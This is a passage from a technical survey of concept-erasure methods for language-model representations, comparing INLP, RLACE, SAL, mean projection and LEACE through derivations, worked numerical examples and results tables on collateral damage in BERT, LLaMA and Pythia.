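They applied the scores to BERT on subject-verb agreement, using sentences from Wikipedia. BERT had to give the correct form of a hidden verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, which it did 98.62 per cent of the time before any edit. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number. The property that should not change was the number of the noun just before the verb when that noun wasn't the subject, like "keys" in the sentence about the boy. In the final layer, the validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4 per cent accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4 per cent accuracy.

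Two of the six methods, INLP and RLACE, delete the concept. RLACE looks for a subspace of fixed rank whose removal makes even the best linear probe predict the concept as poorly as possible. The other four methods switch the concept's value. AlterRep uses the directions that INLP finds to push each hidden state to the other side of the probes' boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train a nonlinear probe and then change the hidden state, within a fixed limit per coordinate, until the probe predicts the other value. The table gives final-layer scores for each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

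| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletion | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Deletion | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |

Canby and colleagues conclude that deletion is far less reliable than switching and may not be an effective way to test what a model uses. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear switches scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12. The two deletion methods scored lowest in nearly every layer.

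The deletion methods scored worse on completeness. On selectivity, which measures collateral damage, they did slightly better than AlterRep and about twice as well as the nonlinear switches. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the design of INLP and RLACE, which both aim to limit damage to the rest of the representation.

Low completeness is also ambiguous for a deletion. With two values, INLP's score of 0.331 means the probe still gave one of them a probability of about 83 per cent on average. The score doesn't depend on whether that value was correct. A probe that answered "plural, 83 per cent" for every sentence would get the same score, although its answers would contain no information about the subject. Something like this could happen if the edit moved all the hidden states to one side of the probe's boundary.

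Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence that corresponds to a switched hidden state, but English has no version of "boy" without grammatical number. The validation probes were therefore not trained on anything like a state with its number deleted, and their predictions for such states may be poor. The researchers defend using frozen probes by arguing that the model is also frozen and cannot adapt to the edit. That is a good reason to use frozen probes when testing how a frozen model responds, but finding out whether the information survived still requires a probe retrained on the edited states.

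### What the selectivity score covers

A selectivity of 0.78 measures damage to only one property, the grammatical number of one other noun. Only about 17 per cent of the test sentences contained such a noun, and the score doesn't measure damage to verb meaning, tense or any other property. The result also depends on the probe. When Canby and colleagues replaced their nonlinear validation probes with linear ones, INLP and RLACE scored lower on selectivity and higher on completeness.

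The two properties were also only weakly correlated. Based on Canby and colleagues' counts for the test set, the other noun was singular in about 86 per cent of sentences with singular subjects and 71 per cent of those with plural subjects. They left this correlation in the training data for the probes that guided the edits, but removed it from the data for the validation probes so that these could measure each property separately. A stronger correlation might have lowered selectivity much further, because of the problem that Kumar and colleagues demonstrated.

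Canby and colleagues also report that the more reliable methods changed BERT's answers more, and they take this as a sign that the scores are useful. The connection came mostly from completeness. The nonlinear methods affected accuracy most at strengths above their most reliable setting, and at those strengths completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower. So a large effect on the task doesn't show that an edit was selective.

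The direction of the effect is more useful for telling the intended change from general damage. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep lowered accuracy by almost 100 percentage points, so BERT chose the wrong verb form nearly every time. General damage should instead push accuracy towards around 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two forms. Direction does not help with a deletion, because losing the concept and general damage would both push accuracy towards guessing.

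### Switching a concept without a probe

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to evaluate a switching method that edits without a probe. To turn "is" into "are", the method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weight vectors. The paper reports higher reliability than earlier methods on the same agreement data and on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tests, using Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

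These scores show whether validation probes detect a change in number and little change elsewhere. The change in the verb is weak evidence that the model uses number, because the direction is chosen to produce that change. At the last layer, a large enough step in that direction will make "are" more probable than "is" even if the hidden state contains no separate representation of the subject's number.

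### Subtracting the loss on a control task

Control tasks seem to offer a simpler correction: measure the loss on a task that doesn't need the concept and subtract it. Consider a hypothetical experiment with these results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Edit | Target task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the concept | 20 | 8 |
| Delete equally many random directions | 2 | 2 |

The erasure lowered the target task's score by 20 points. Subtracting the 2-point drop from random deletion gives a target effect of 18 points, while subtracting the control task's 8-point drop gives 12. Subtracting both would count some harm twice, because the 8 points already include any harm from deleting that many directions. The two estimates differ by 6 points because the control task's score dropped by 8 points after the erasure but only 2 after the random deletion. Either the concept directions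 also matter for things other than the concept, or the control task depends on the concept.

The estimate of 12 is valid only if the two tasks are about equally difficult, so that a lost point of accuracy reflects the same amount of damage on each. If the control task is a choice between two answers and accuracy fell from 58 to 50 per cent, it fell to chance, and more damage would not be expected to lower it further. The same disturbance might therefore have lowered accuracy on the target task by far more than 8 points, and the target effect could be anywhere from zero to 12. A very easy control task also underestimates the damage, because its answers change only after a large disturbance. A control task that is harder than the target task will tend to overestimate the damage if small disturbances can change many of its answers.

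Subtraction also assumes that the two tasks are equally sensitive to this particular edit. If the edit does s times as much collateral damage to the target task as to the control task, then

target effect = 20 − 8s

This gives 12 points when s = 1, 4 when s = 2, and 0 when s = 2.5. The random deletion lowered the scores on both tasks by 2 points, which suggests that they are about equally sensitive to a small disturbance spread over random directions. But these equal losses don't rule out that the readouts for the target task overlap more with the concept directions, for instance because the task uses several features that correlate with the concept.

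Finally, the control task must not depend on the concept. Filling in missing prepositions depends partly on grammatical number, because "between" usually needs a plural noun or a pair of nouns after it. If 6 of the 8 points came from such cases, the collateral damage would be 2 points and the target effect would be 18. When this assumption fails, the concept looks less important than it is. Violating the other two assumptions can cause errors in either direction.

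| Situation | Collateral damage on target task | Target effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 8 | 12 |
| Control task has fallen to chance | 8 or more | 12 or less |
| Target task is twice as sensitive | 16 | 4 |
| Target task is half as sensitive | 4 | 16 |
| Losing the concept explains 6 of the control task's 8 points | 2 | 18 |

The figure of 12 is also uncertain because of sampling error in the four accuracies it depends on, one before and one after the edit for each task. With 400 questions per task and accuracies near 80 per cent, each accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the result would be 4 points, giving a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 20. Using the same questions before and after the edit usually narrows this interval.

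A researcher can reduce these problems by choosing, before seeing any results, several control tasks whose formats and starting accuracies are close to those of the target task. If the estimates agree, the flaws of any one task matter less. Giving the erased labels back, as in the restoration test of Elazar and colleagues, might also show whether a control task depends on the concept, though the earlier caveats still apply.

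### Damage at different strengths in image models

Researchers often test image generators for this kind of damage, because developers want to remove one style or character without spoiling other images. The researchers check whether the model can still draw the concepts it should keep, and whether its images for unrelated captions have changed.

*RASteer* (2026) removes a concept by pushing hidden states away from it. As the push got stronger, a classifier's accuracy in recognising the retained concepts fell from 99.3 to 98.1 per cent for specific subjects such as Snoopy, and from 99.0 to 93.3 per cent for artistic styles. Images for ordinary captions also differed more from the originals.

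For specific subjects, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points over the whole range. A second measure, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, worsened steadily for both the retained concepts and the ordinary captions. A retained subject can stay recognisable while its picture changes in other ways, so researchers who measured only recognition would have missed much of the change.

Repeated edits pose a similar problem. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) erased 100 artistic styles one after another and found that the existing methods that erased most thoroughly also damaged retained concepts or unrelated images. The paper reports that its own method better balances erasure with preservation. These experiments aim to remove content, and neither tests whether a model uses a concept. But a researcher running INLP could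 plot the performance losses on target and control tasks after each round in the same way. If the two grow together from the start, general damage becomes a more plausible explanation for the loss on the target task.

### Document embeddings on a broad benchmark

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broader tests of this kind on language data. They studied document embeddings, which represent each text as a single vector so that a search system can find texts with similar vectors. The vectors also reflect a text's source and language, which can make two texts about the same event look unrelated. They used LEACE to erase that information.

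The erasure greatly improved cross-language search, the task it was meant for, because the erased information had been interfering with the matching. With the embedding model E5-base, a search using a Swiss court summary in German or French returned the matching summary in the other language as its first result 17.8 per cent of the time before the erasure and 74.8 per cent afterwards.

To look for collateral damage, Fan and colleagues took erasers fitted to one collection of texts and applied them to unrelated tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. One eraser removed the difference between congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles, and the other removed the difference between court-case summaries from LexisNexis and from Wikipedia. They tested both erasers on two embedding models and 16 tasks: five on searching legal texts, three on searching news, and eight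 on judging how similar two sentences are.

The eight search tasks give 32 comparisons between scores before and after erasure. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the largest fall was 0.009, the largest rise was 0.021, and the changes averaged zero. Fan and colleagues report that the sentence-similarity scores were mostly unchanged or very slightly higher. One of the news tasks was unlikely to reveal any damage, because both models scored about zero on it before erasure.

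A finding of no damage is convincing only if the benchmark could have detected damage. For comparison, Fan and colleagues also deleted the first principal component of the embeddings, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. This drastically lowered both models' performance on the legal search tasks. The tasks were therefore sensitive to the loss of a single direction, and the erasers avoided the directions that the tasks depended on.

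The test was still fairly easy to pass. Texts that are neither bill summaries nor newspaper articles may hardly vary along the direction separating the two, so deleting that direction would barely change their embeddings. Damage is more likely when the erased concept varies across the texts and correlates with their content. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could distort similarities in that case, and cite earlier work in which removing language information with LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search.

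Document embeddings are also the final output of their models, and the search system only has to compare them with one another. The benchmark results therefore don't show how the later layers of a language model would respond to an edited state.

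## How minimal-change erasure works

LEACE, the method behind the document-embedding results, is one of several erasers designed to remove a concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible. *LEACE* proves that some linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the classes of a concept have different mean hidden states. To prevent any linear probe from doing so, an eraser therefore only has to make the means equal.

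### Equal means leave a linear probe guessing

A constant guess ignores the hidden state. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes it as always predicting the labels in their overall proportions. Whether a probe beats this guess depends on the loss used to score it. A loss is a penalty that depends on how far each prediction is from the correct label, and training a probe means minimising it. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one whose curve never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Logistic loss and squared error are both convex.

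The proof relies on Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. Suppose a probe gives two plural nouns scores of −1 and 3, where a positive score is correct. The logistic losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. If both nouns had the mean score of 1, each loss would be 0.31.

Now let the probe's score be w·h + b, and let μ_z be the mean hidden state of class z. Since the score is linear, its mean over the class is w·μ_z + b, and Jensen's inequality gives

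mean loss on class z ≥ loss on class z if every score were w·μ_z + b

If every class has the same mean μ, the score on the right is w·μ + b for all of them, which is a constant guess. The probe's loss is therefore at least as high as that of a constant guess, whatever its weights. With more than two classes, the probe gives one score per class, and the same argument applies.

Conversely, if the class means differ, some probe does better than the best constant guess. Suppose the two classes make up shares p and 1 − p of the data. If the probe starts from the best constant guess and its weights move slightly in the direction of the difference between the means, the logistic loss initially falls at a rate of p(1 − p) times the distance between the means.

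We can state the condition in terms of covariance too. Let z_j be 1 for examples in class j and 0 for the rest, and let p_j be the share of examples in that class. Then for each coordinate h_i of the hidden state,

Cov(h_i, z_j) = p_j × (mean of h_i in class j − overall mean of h_i)

All these covariances are zero exactly when every class has the same mean.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a linear rule can sometimes classify well even when the class means are equal. Suppose that along one direction 90 per cent of singular nouns have a coordinate of 1 and the rest have −9, while plurals have the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, but a rule that labels every positive value singular is right 90 per cent of the time. Training with a logistic loss would not find this rule, because the large errors on the other 10 per cent outweigh the gains. The theorem also covers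 only linear probes, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure.

### How many directions an eraser must delete

All the erasers in this section are affine, which means that they multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a constant:

h' = Ph + b

Let C be the matrix of covariances between hidden states and labels, with a row for each coordinate and a column for each class. After the edit, these covariances become PC, since adding a constant doesn't affect them. So the edit erases the concept linearly exactly when

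PC = 0

Column j of C points from the overall mean to the mean of class j, scaled by p_j. Because the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, the columns add up to zero, so each one can be computed from the others. Erasing a concept with c classes therefore requires deleting at most c − 1 directions. It takes fewer if the means line up, so one direction is enough if, for example, the means for singular, dual and plural nouns all lie on one line.

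By this count, erasing the 12 coarse parts of speech requires deleting at most 11 directions, whereas INLP deleted 264 in the first BERT experiment. For the 41 dependency labels, the maximum is 40, and INLP deleted 738.

### Why INLP deletes so many more

INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the concept, and this usually differs from the direction in which the class means differ. Let Δ be the difference between the means of two classes. Deleting a direction w of length one leaves a difference of

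Δ − (w·Δ)w

This is zero only if w lies along Δ. Otherwise the means still differ, and INLP needs another round. If the cosine between w and the remaining difference were 0.3 in every round, each round would leave 91 per cent of the difference's squared length, and it would take 25 rounds to get below 10 per cent of the original.

The direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the direction along which the class means differ. Suppose the hidden state has two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and the concept covaries only with x₁, so the class means differ only along (1, 0). Much of the variation in x₁ is unrelated to the concept but shared with x₂, so subtracting 0.8x₂ cancels part of it. The best least-squares probe therefore has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Deleting that direction puts every state on the line through (0.8,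 1), where the concept is still readable because x₁ still contributes. A second round deletes this line too and leaves nothing. Deleting (1, 0) instead would have erased the concept in one round and kept x₂.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) use this mismatch to prove that INLP with least-squares probes does not find the smallest set of directions to delete. They also prove that repeated deletion removes no more directions than necessary if each round deletes the direction that covaries most with the concept, instead of the one that predicts it best.

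The support vector machine, the classifier used in the original INLP experiments, has a further problem. Its direction depends on the examples near the boundary between the classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that examples deep inside each class may have no influence on it. Two datasets with the same outer points can therefore give the same direction, even though deleting that direction mixes the classes well in one dataset and leaves them largely separate in the other.

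When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they took the many rounds it needed as evidence that dozens or hundreds of directions span the gender subspace of word embeddings. The equal-means theorem suggests instead that, although linear probes may be able to predict gender from many different directions, an eraser has to delete only one to make them all fail.

### Mean projection

Mean projection deletes the difference between the class means directly. It takes a set of hidden states and their labels, averages the states in each class, and projects out Δ:

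h' = h − (Δ·h / Δ·Δ)Δ

Both class means now have the same coordinate along Δ, the only direction in which they differed, so the theorem guarantees that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. This guarantee is exact for the data used to estimate the means. On new data, the true means will differ slightly from the estimates, so a little of the concept may remain.

For more than two classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take each class mean and subtract the mean of all the other classes. This gives one vector per class, but at most c − 1 of them are independent, for the same reason as before.

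Haghighatkhah and colleagues judged erasers by a stricter standard, the number of mistakes the best linear classifier makes after the edit. Mean projection can do badly by this standard because a few extreme examples can pull a class mean away from most of the class. Their alternative uses the Tukey median, a centre point that maximises the smallest number of the class's points in any half-space containing it. Removing the resulting direction guarantees at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions, since 7,500 examples per class and 300 dimensions give only 25 guaranteed mistakes out of 15,000 examples. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend mean projection in practice.

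### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, start from the covariance matrix C instead of the means. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), applies a singular value decomposition to C, which yields perpendicular directions in hidden-state space. The directions are ordered by their singular values, which measure how strongly the hidden state covaries with the labels along each one. SAL then deletes the first k directions by orthogonal projection.

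The researcher chooses a threshold that determines k, the number of directions SAL deletes. SAL uses the smallest k for which the largest singular value is more than the threshold times the largest one it leaves in place. If SAL deletes every direction with a nonzero singular value, then PC = 0, and *LEACE* shows that the erasure is complete in the linear sense. If k is smaller, some of the covariance remains and the guarantee fails.

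Complete SAL deletes the same subspace as mean projection, because the columns of C are the differences between the class means and the overall mean. With two classes, that subspace is the single direction Δ, so deleting one direction should be enough if the states and labels are centred on zero. But in one experiment on gender in word embeddings, Shao and colleagues found that deleting the first direction had no effect on a linear classifier, while deleting two reduced its accuracy to near chance. This would happen if they had not centred the states and labels, because the first direction would then mostly reflect the average word vector, and the difference between the classes would come second.

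### RLACE

RLACE treats erasure as a game between a probe and an eraser. It takes labelled hidden states and a value of k that the researcher has chosen in advance. The probe's weights θ minimise the loss on the edited states, while the eraser picks an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions and maximises the same loss:

min over θ, max over P: sum over examples of loss(y, θ·Ph)

Here y is the label. Since a larger k does more damage, Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that maximises the loss.

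They solve the game exactly for squared error with a single numerical label. The best single direction to delete is that of the covariance between the hidden states and the label. After it is deleted, the best linear prediction explains none of the label's variance. For a concept with two classes, that direction is again Δ.

Their paper gives no such formula for the logistic loss, and the set of projections is awkward to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the mixtures. This set consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed number. The algorithm repeatedly improves the probe, improves the eraser and moves the eraser back into this set. In their experiments, the matrix it found was close to a true projection.

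Unlike mean projection, RLACE is not guaranteed to reach the solution on a given run. In practice, removing one direction was enough to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, where INLP needed to remove about 100. The equal-means theorem explains why one could be enough and shows that, with two classes, mean projection is the only orthogonal projection that erases the concept by deleting one direction. In this case, RLACE uses a long search to find an edit that a researcher can compute directly from the two class averages.

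### Deriving LEACE

Mean projection, SAL and RLACE all use orthogonal projections, which move each state to the nearest point of the subspace they project onto. But the condition PC = 0 fixes only which directions the edit must delete. It leaves open which subspace the states end up in, and LEACE chooses that subspace to minimise the average change:

minimise the mean of ‖Ph + b − h‖², subject to PC = 0

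For any P, the mean squared change is the sum of a part that varies between states and the squared length of the average shift. The constant b affects only the average shift. Setting b = μ − Pμ makes that shift zero, so the edit preserves the overall mean.

We can find P one coordinate at a time, because the squared change is a sum over coordinates and each row of P determines only one of them. For each coordinate, we find the linear readout that stays closest to it on average while having zero covariance with the concept.

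Whitening turns this into ordinary geometry. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying the centred state h − μ by

S = Σ^(−1/2)

gives a vector whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For two readouts of this whitened vector, the mean squared difference is simply the squared distance between their weight vectors. A readout has zero covariance with the concept exactly when its weights are perpendicular to the columns of SC. The closest permitted readout is therefore the one we get by projecting the original weights perpendicularly, deleting the part that lies in the span of those columns.

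Writing Π for the orthogonal projection onto that span, we get the LEACE formula:

h' = h − S⁻¹ΠS(h − μ)

The steps are as follows:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten: g = S(h − μ).
2. Take the part of g that covaries with the concept: Πg.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result: h' = h − S⁻¹Πg.

If the hidden states don't vary in some direction, S has no inverse, so the researcher uses a pseudoinverse instead. The researcher computes μ, Σ and C from the labelled hidden states and can update all three batch by batch without storing the states. LEACE deletes the same subspace as complete SAL and gives the same guarantee of linear erasure. It also works for numerical concepts, such as sentence length, if the loss is squared error.

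With two classes the formula becomes simpler. Let v = Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives the weights of the best least-squares probe up to scale. Then

h' = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·Δ]Δ

The formula for mean projection, with the same correction for the mean, has Δ instead of v inside the brackets. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the direction that least-squares INLP would delete, and subtracts it along the direction that mean projection would delete.

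### The two-feature example

We can now apply LEACE to the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 and the concept covaries only with x₁. Take the state (2, 1). The covariance matrix and the whitening matrix are

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

S ≈ [1.49, −0.75; −0.75, 1.49]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Whitening turns (2, 1) into about (2.24, 0). It turns the concept direction (1, 0) into (1.49, −0.75), which points the same way as (0.89, −0.45). The part of the whitened state along that direction is (1.79, −0.89), and undoing the whitening turns this part into (1.2, 0). Subtracting it from the original state leaves (0.8, 1).

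The same calculation for any state gives

(x₁, x₂) → (0.8x₂, x₂)

LEACE has replaced x₁ by the best prediction of x₁ from x₂. The new first feature can't covary with the concept because it depends only on x₂. The change is x₁ − 0.8x₂, and its mean square is

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36

Orthogonal deletion replaces x₁ with 0, so its mean squared change is the full variance of x₁, which is 1. The table compares these edits with INLP, assuming INLP uses least-squares probes.

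| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Concept still linearly readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 0.22 | Yes |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | 2 | No |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, x₂) | 1 | No |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.36 | No |

The first round of INLP makes the smallest change, but only because it doesn't finish the job.

### Why an oblique projection changes less

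Both LEACE and mean projection move each state parallel to (1, 0), because that is the direction they have to delete. Mean projection moves the state to the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is perpendicular to (1, 0). LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves the state to a slanted line, x₁ = 0.8x₂, which runs through the middle of the data.

The vertical line is the right place to stop if all we know is that x₁ has a mean of zero. But x₂ tells us more. When x₂ is 1, x₁ is 0.8 on average, so moving it to 0.8 usually changes it less than moving it to 0. The rule is not better for every state:

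| Original state | Squared change, orthogonal | Squared change, LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1.44 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.64 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 3.24 |

LEACE does worse on the last two states, but with a correlation of 0.8, states near (1, 1) are much more common than states near (−1, 1).

LEACE's advantage over orthogonal deletion depends on how well the other features predict the deleted one. If the two features have correlation ρ, LEACE's mean squared change is 1 − ρ², which is about 0.02 when ρ is 0.99. When ρ is 0, LEACE and orthogonal deletion make the same edit. *LEACE* gives a similar example with four data points, in which an oblique projection reduces the mean squared change from 2 to 1.

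### The smallest change by every quadratic measure

Mean squared distance is a somewhat arbitrary measure of damage because it weights every coordinate equally, although later layers may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. If the best eraser depended on those sensitivities, a researcher would have to know them to find it.

The choice of weights doesn't matter for LEACE. The derivation found the closest permitted replacement for each coordinate separately, and the same argument works for any linear readout u·h. An affine edit that erases the concept changes this readout to u·(Ph + b), another linear readout that has zero covariance with the concept. Among such edits, the projection in whitened space keeps the readout as close as possible to u·h in mean square, and LEACE performs that projection for every u at once.

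It follows that no other such edit disturbs any fixed linear readout less. A general quadratic measure of change is a sum of squared changes in readouts with non-negative weights, so an edit that minimises every term also minimises the sum. *LEACE* proves that the edit is optimal under all such measures and notes that, for small edits, they can approximate other measures of the difference between the original and edited states, including the KL divergence.

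For a concept with two classes, let w be Δ scaled to length one. By the earlier damage formula, mean projection that preserves the mean disturbs a readout u by (u·w)² times the variance along w. Under LEACE, the second factor shrinks to the part of that variance that the perpendicular directions can't predict:

mean squared damage = (u·w)² × unpredictable variance along w

In the two-feature example, this factor falls from 1 to 0.36. The overlap (u·w)² is the same for both methods, so LEACE reduces the damage to every overlapping readout by the same proportion, here 64 per cent. But a readout with a large overlap still changes substantially if the rest of the hidden state predicts the deleted coordinate poorly.

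### Using the labels while editing

LEACE needs labels to fit the eraser, but it can then edit new hidden states without knowing their labels. If the labels are available during the edit as well, *LEACE* shows that a still smaller change is possible:

h' = h − (μ_z − μ)

This shifts all the states in each class by the same amount, so that the class mean equals the overall mean. The differences between states within a class don't change, so no direction disappears. The mean squared change is the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean.

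In the two-feature example, suppose the two classes are equally common and their means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Shifting each class so that its mean is zero gives a mean squared change of 0.25, compared with 0.36 for ordinary LEACE. If the means are only 0.1 from zero, the change from shifting falls to 0.01, while LEACE's stays at 0.36. Ordinary LEACE edits each state without using its class label, so it has to remove all the unpredictable variation along (1, 0), even when the class means are close together. This is consistent with LEACE's optimality, which applies only to edits that are affine functions of the hidden state alone.

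### Keeping the edited states from growing

Like the oblique projections that Samanta and colleagues analysed, LEACE can make a vector longer. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1). When *LEACE* applied the method at every layer of a language model, the hidden states in some models grew so large at certain layers that the output was no longer a valid number. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't raise the variance of any coordinate on the data used to fit it, so numerical error or hidden states unlike those in that data probably contributed.

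The remedy mixes the LEACE matrix P with the orthogonal projection Q from complete SAL:

P' = αP + (1 − α)Q

If the total variance after LEACE exceeds the original variance, the procedure sets α to make the two equal. The mixture still erases the concept because PC and QC are both zero. Its mean squared change is larger than LEACE's but never greater than SAL's, and in practice it stopped the runaway growth.

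## How much the measured effect shrinks under minimal-change erasure

Several experiments have compared LEACE with older erasers on the same model and concept, showing how much of an apparent effect disappears when the edit is smaller.

### One layer of BERT at a time

*LEACE* repeats amnesic probing on BERT-base with the words left visible, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the hidden states by 360, almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than if it always guessed the most common one. LEACE lowered the rank by 17, the most that 18 classes can require.

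INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6. With LEACE, accuracy changed little up to layer 8 and fell furthest at layer 11. The paper concludes that part of speech affects BERT's predictions mainly in layer 11. It also concludes that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

The random control in this experiment deleted 18 directions, so its rank roughly matched LEACE's but not INLP's. When Elazar and colleagues compared INLP with random deletion of equal rank at each layer, the gap for coarse part of speech was also largest at layer 11. The two experiments used different tag sets and may number the layers differently. Still, the agreement suggests that much of the peak at layer 6 came from the number of deleted directions, which a matched-rank control can correct for.

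The same paper erases gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 per cent on the original representations to 77.3 per cent on the edited ones. Some of this drop may not be collateral damage, because the classifier had been using gender. The gap between women and men in the share of people whose profession it recognised (a root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent and the gap to 0.158. The gap can widen again because LEACE makes the average representations of women and men equal over the whole dataset, not within each profession.

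### Every layer of a language model

*LEACE* also erases part of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models, to stop later layers from rebuilding the concept, in a procedure called concept scrubbing. It uses SAL for comparison instead of INLP because, according to the paper, using INLP on several layers damages a model so much that its output becomes gibberish.

The models are three sizes of LLaMA and four of Pythia, an openly available model family. The paper used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the models. For the random control, it deleted an equal number of random directions at every layer, drawing new ones for each batch. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, which is the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each byte. One extra bit means the model gave the text half the probability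 per byte.

| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
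| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL by 2.55 bits. Across the seven models, SAL's increase was 1.2 to 2.5 times LEACE's. The paper attributes the difference to collateral damage and points out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

The paper does not discuss the implications for the random control, but the table suggests that the control could not have revealed SAL's extra damage. LEACE and SAL delete the same number of directions, so the same control applies to both, and in LLaMA 7B it did no measurable harm. Subtracting its effect leaves 1.04 bits for LEACE and 2.55 for SAL, and each figure looks like the effect of removing only the target information. The control did no measurable harm partly because it deletes fewer than 20 random directions out of LLaMA 7B's 4,096,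 which carry under half a per cent of a hidden state's squared length. Nadaf's objection to a control matched only on rank applies here too.

Unlike LEACE, SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between features and has no constant term to preserve the mean. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, so some of SAL's extra damage may come from zeroing coordinates that are normally far from zero, as when Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

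### Worse than knowing only word frequencies

The last column of the table gives the loss of a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information would still represent the topic and the meanings of the preceding words, so we might expect it to do better than this baseline. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse. The 6.9B model has a loss of 3.57, against 2.66 for the baseline. This suggests that even LEACE disturbs much more than part of speech when applied at every layer, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

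The results across model sizes support the same conclusion. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the loss after LEACE is 2.79, 2.25, 3.57 and 3.20, while the unedited loss falls steadily. It would be odd if the models' use of part of speech rose and fell like this. In the LLaMA models, the loss after LEACE rises smoothly with size and stays well below the baseline.

Another possible explanation is that losing part of speech alone raises a model's loss above the baseline. A frozen model can't switch to predicting from word frequencies when it loses a concept, and it may remain confident in predictions that are now wrong. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of tokens, for example, the baseline's loss is 4.3 bits whenever "the" comes next. A model that wrongly predicts a noun might give "the" a probability of 0.1 per cent, and its loss would then be 10 bits.

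Part of speech also correlates with frequency, since determiners and punctuation marks are common and most individual nouns are rare. Erasing part of speech may therefore remove some of the information that the baseline uses, and it is debatable whether that counts as collateral damage. The hidden states of some models also grow under repeated LEACE edits, and even growth too small to produce invalid numbers could make the predictions worse. That would be collateral damage, but we would learn little from it about which features share directions with part of speech.

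Erasing an unrelated concept with about as many classes from every layer could help tell these explanations apart. If that also pushed Pythia 6.9B's loss above the baseline, we could infer little about part of speech from the original result. *LEACE* acknowledges that concept scrubbing needs more validation and calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

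### Three erasers in the original experiment

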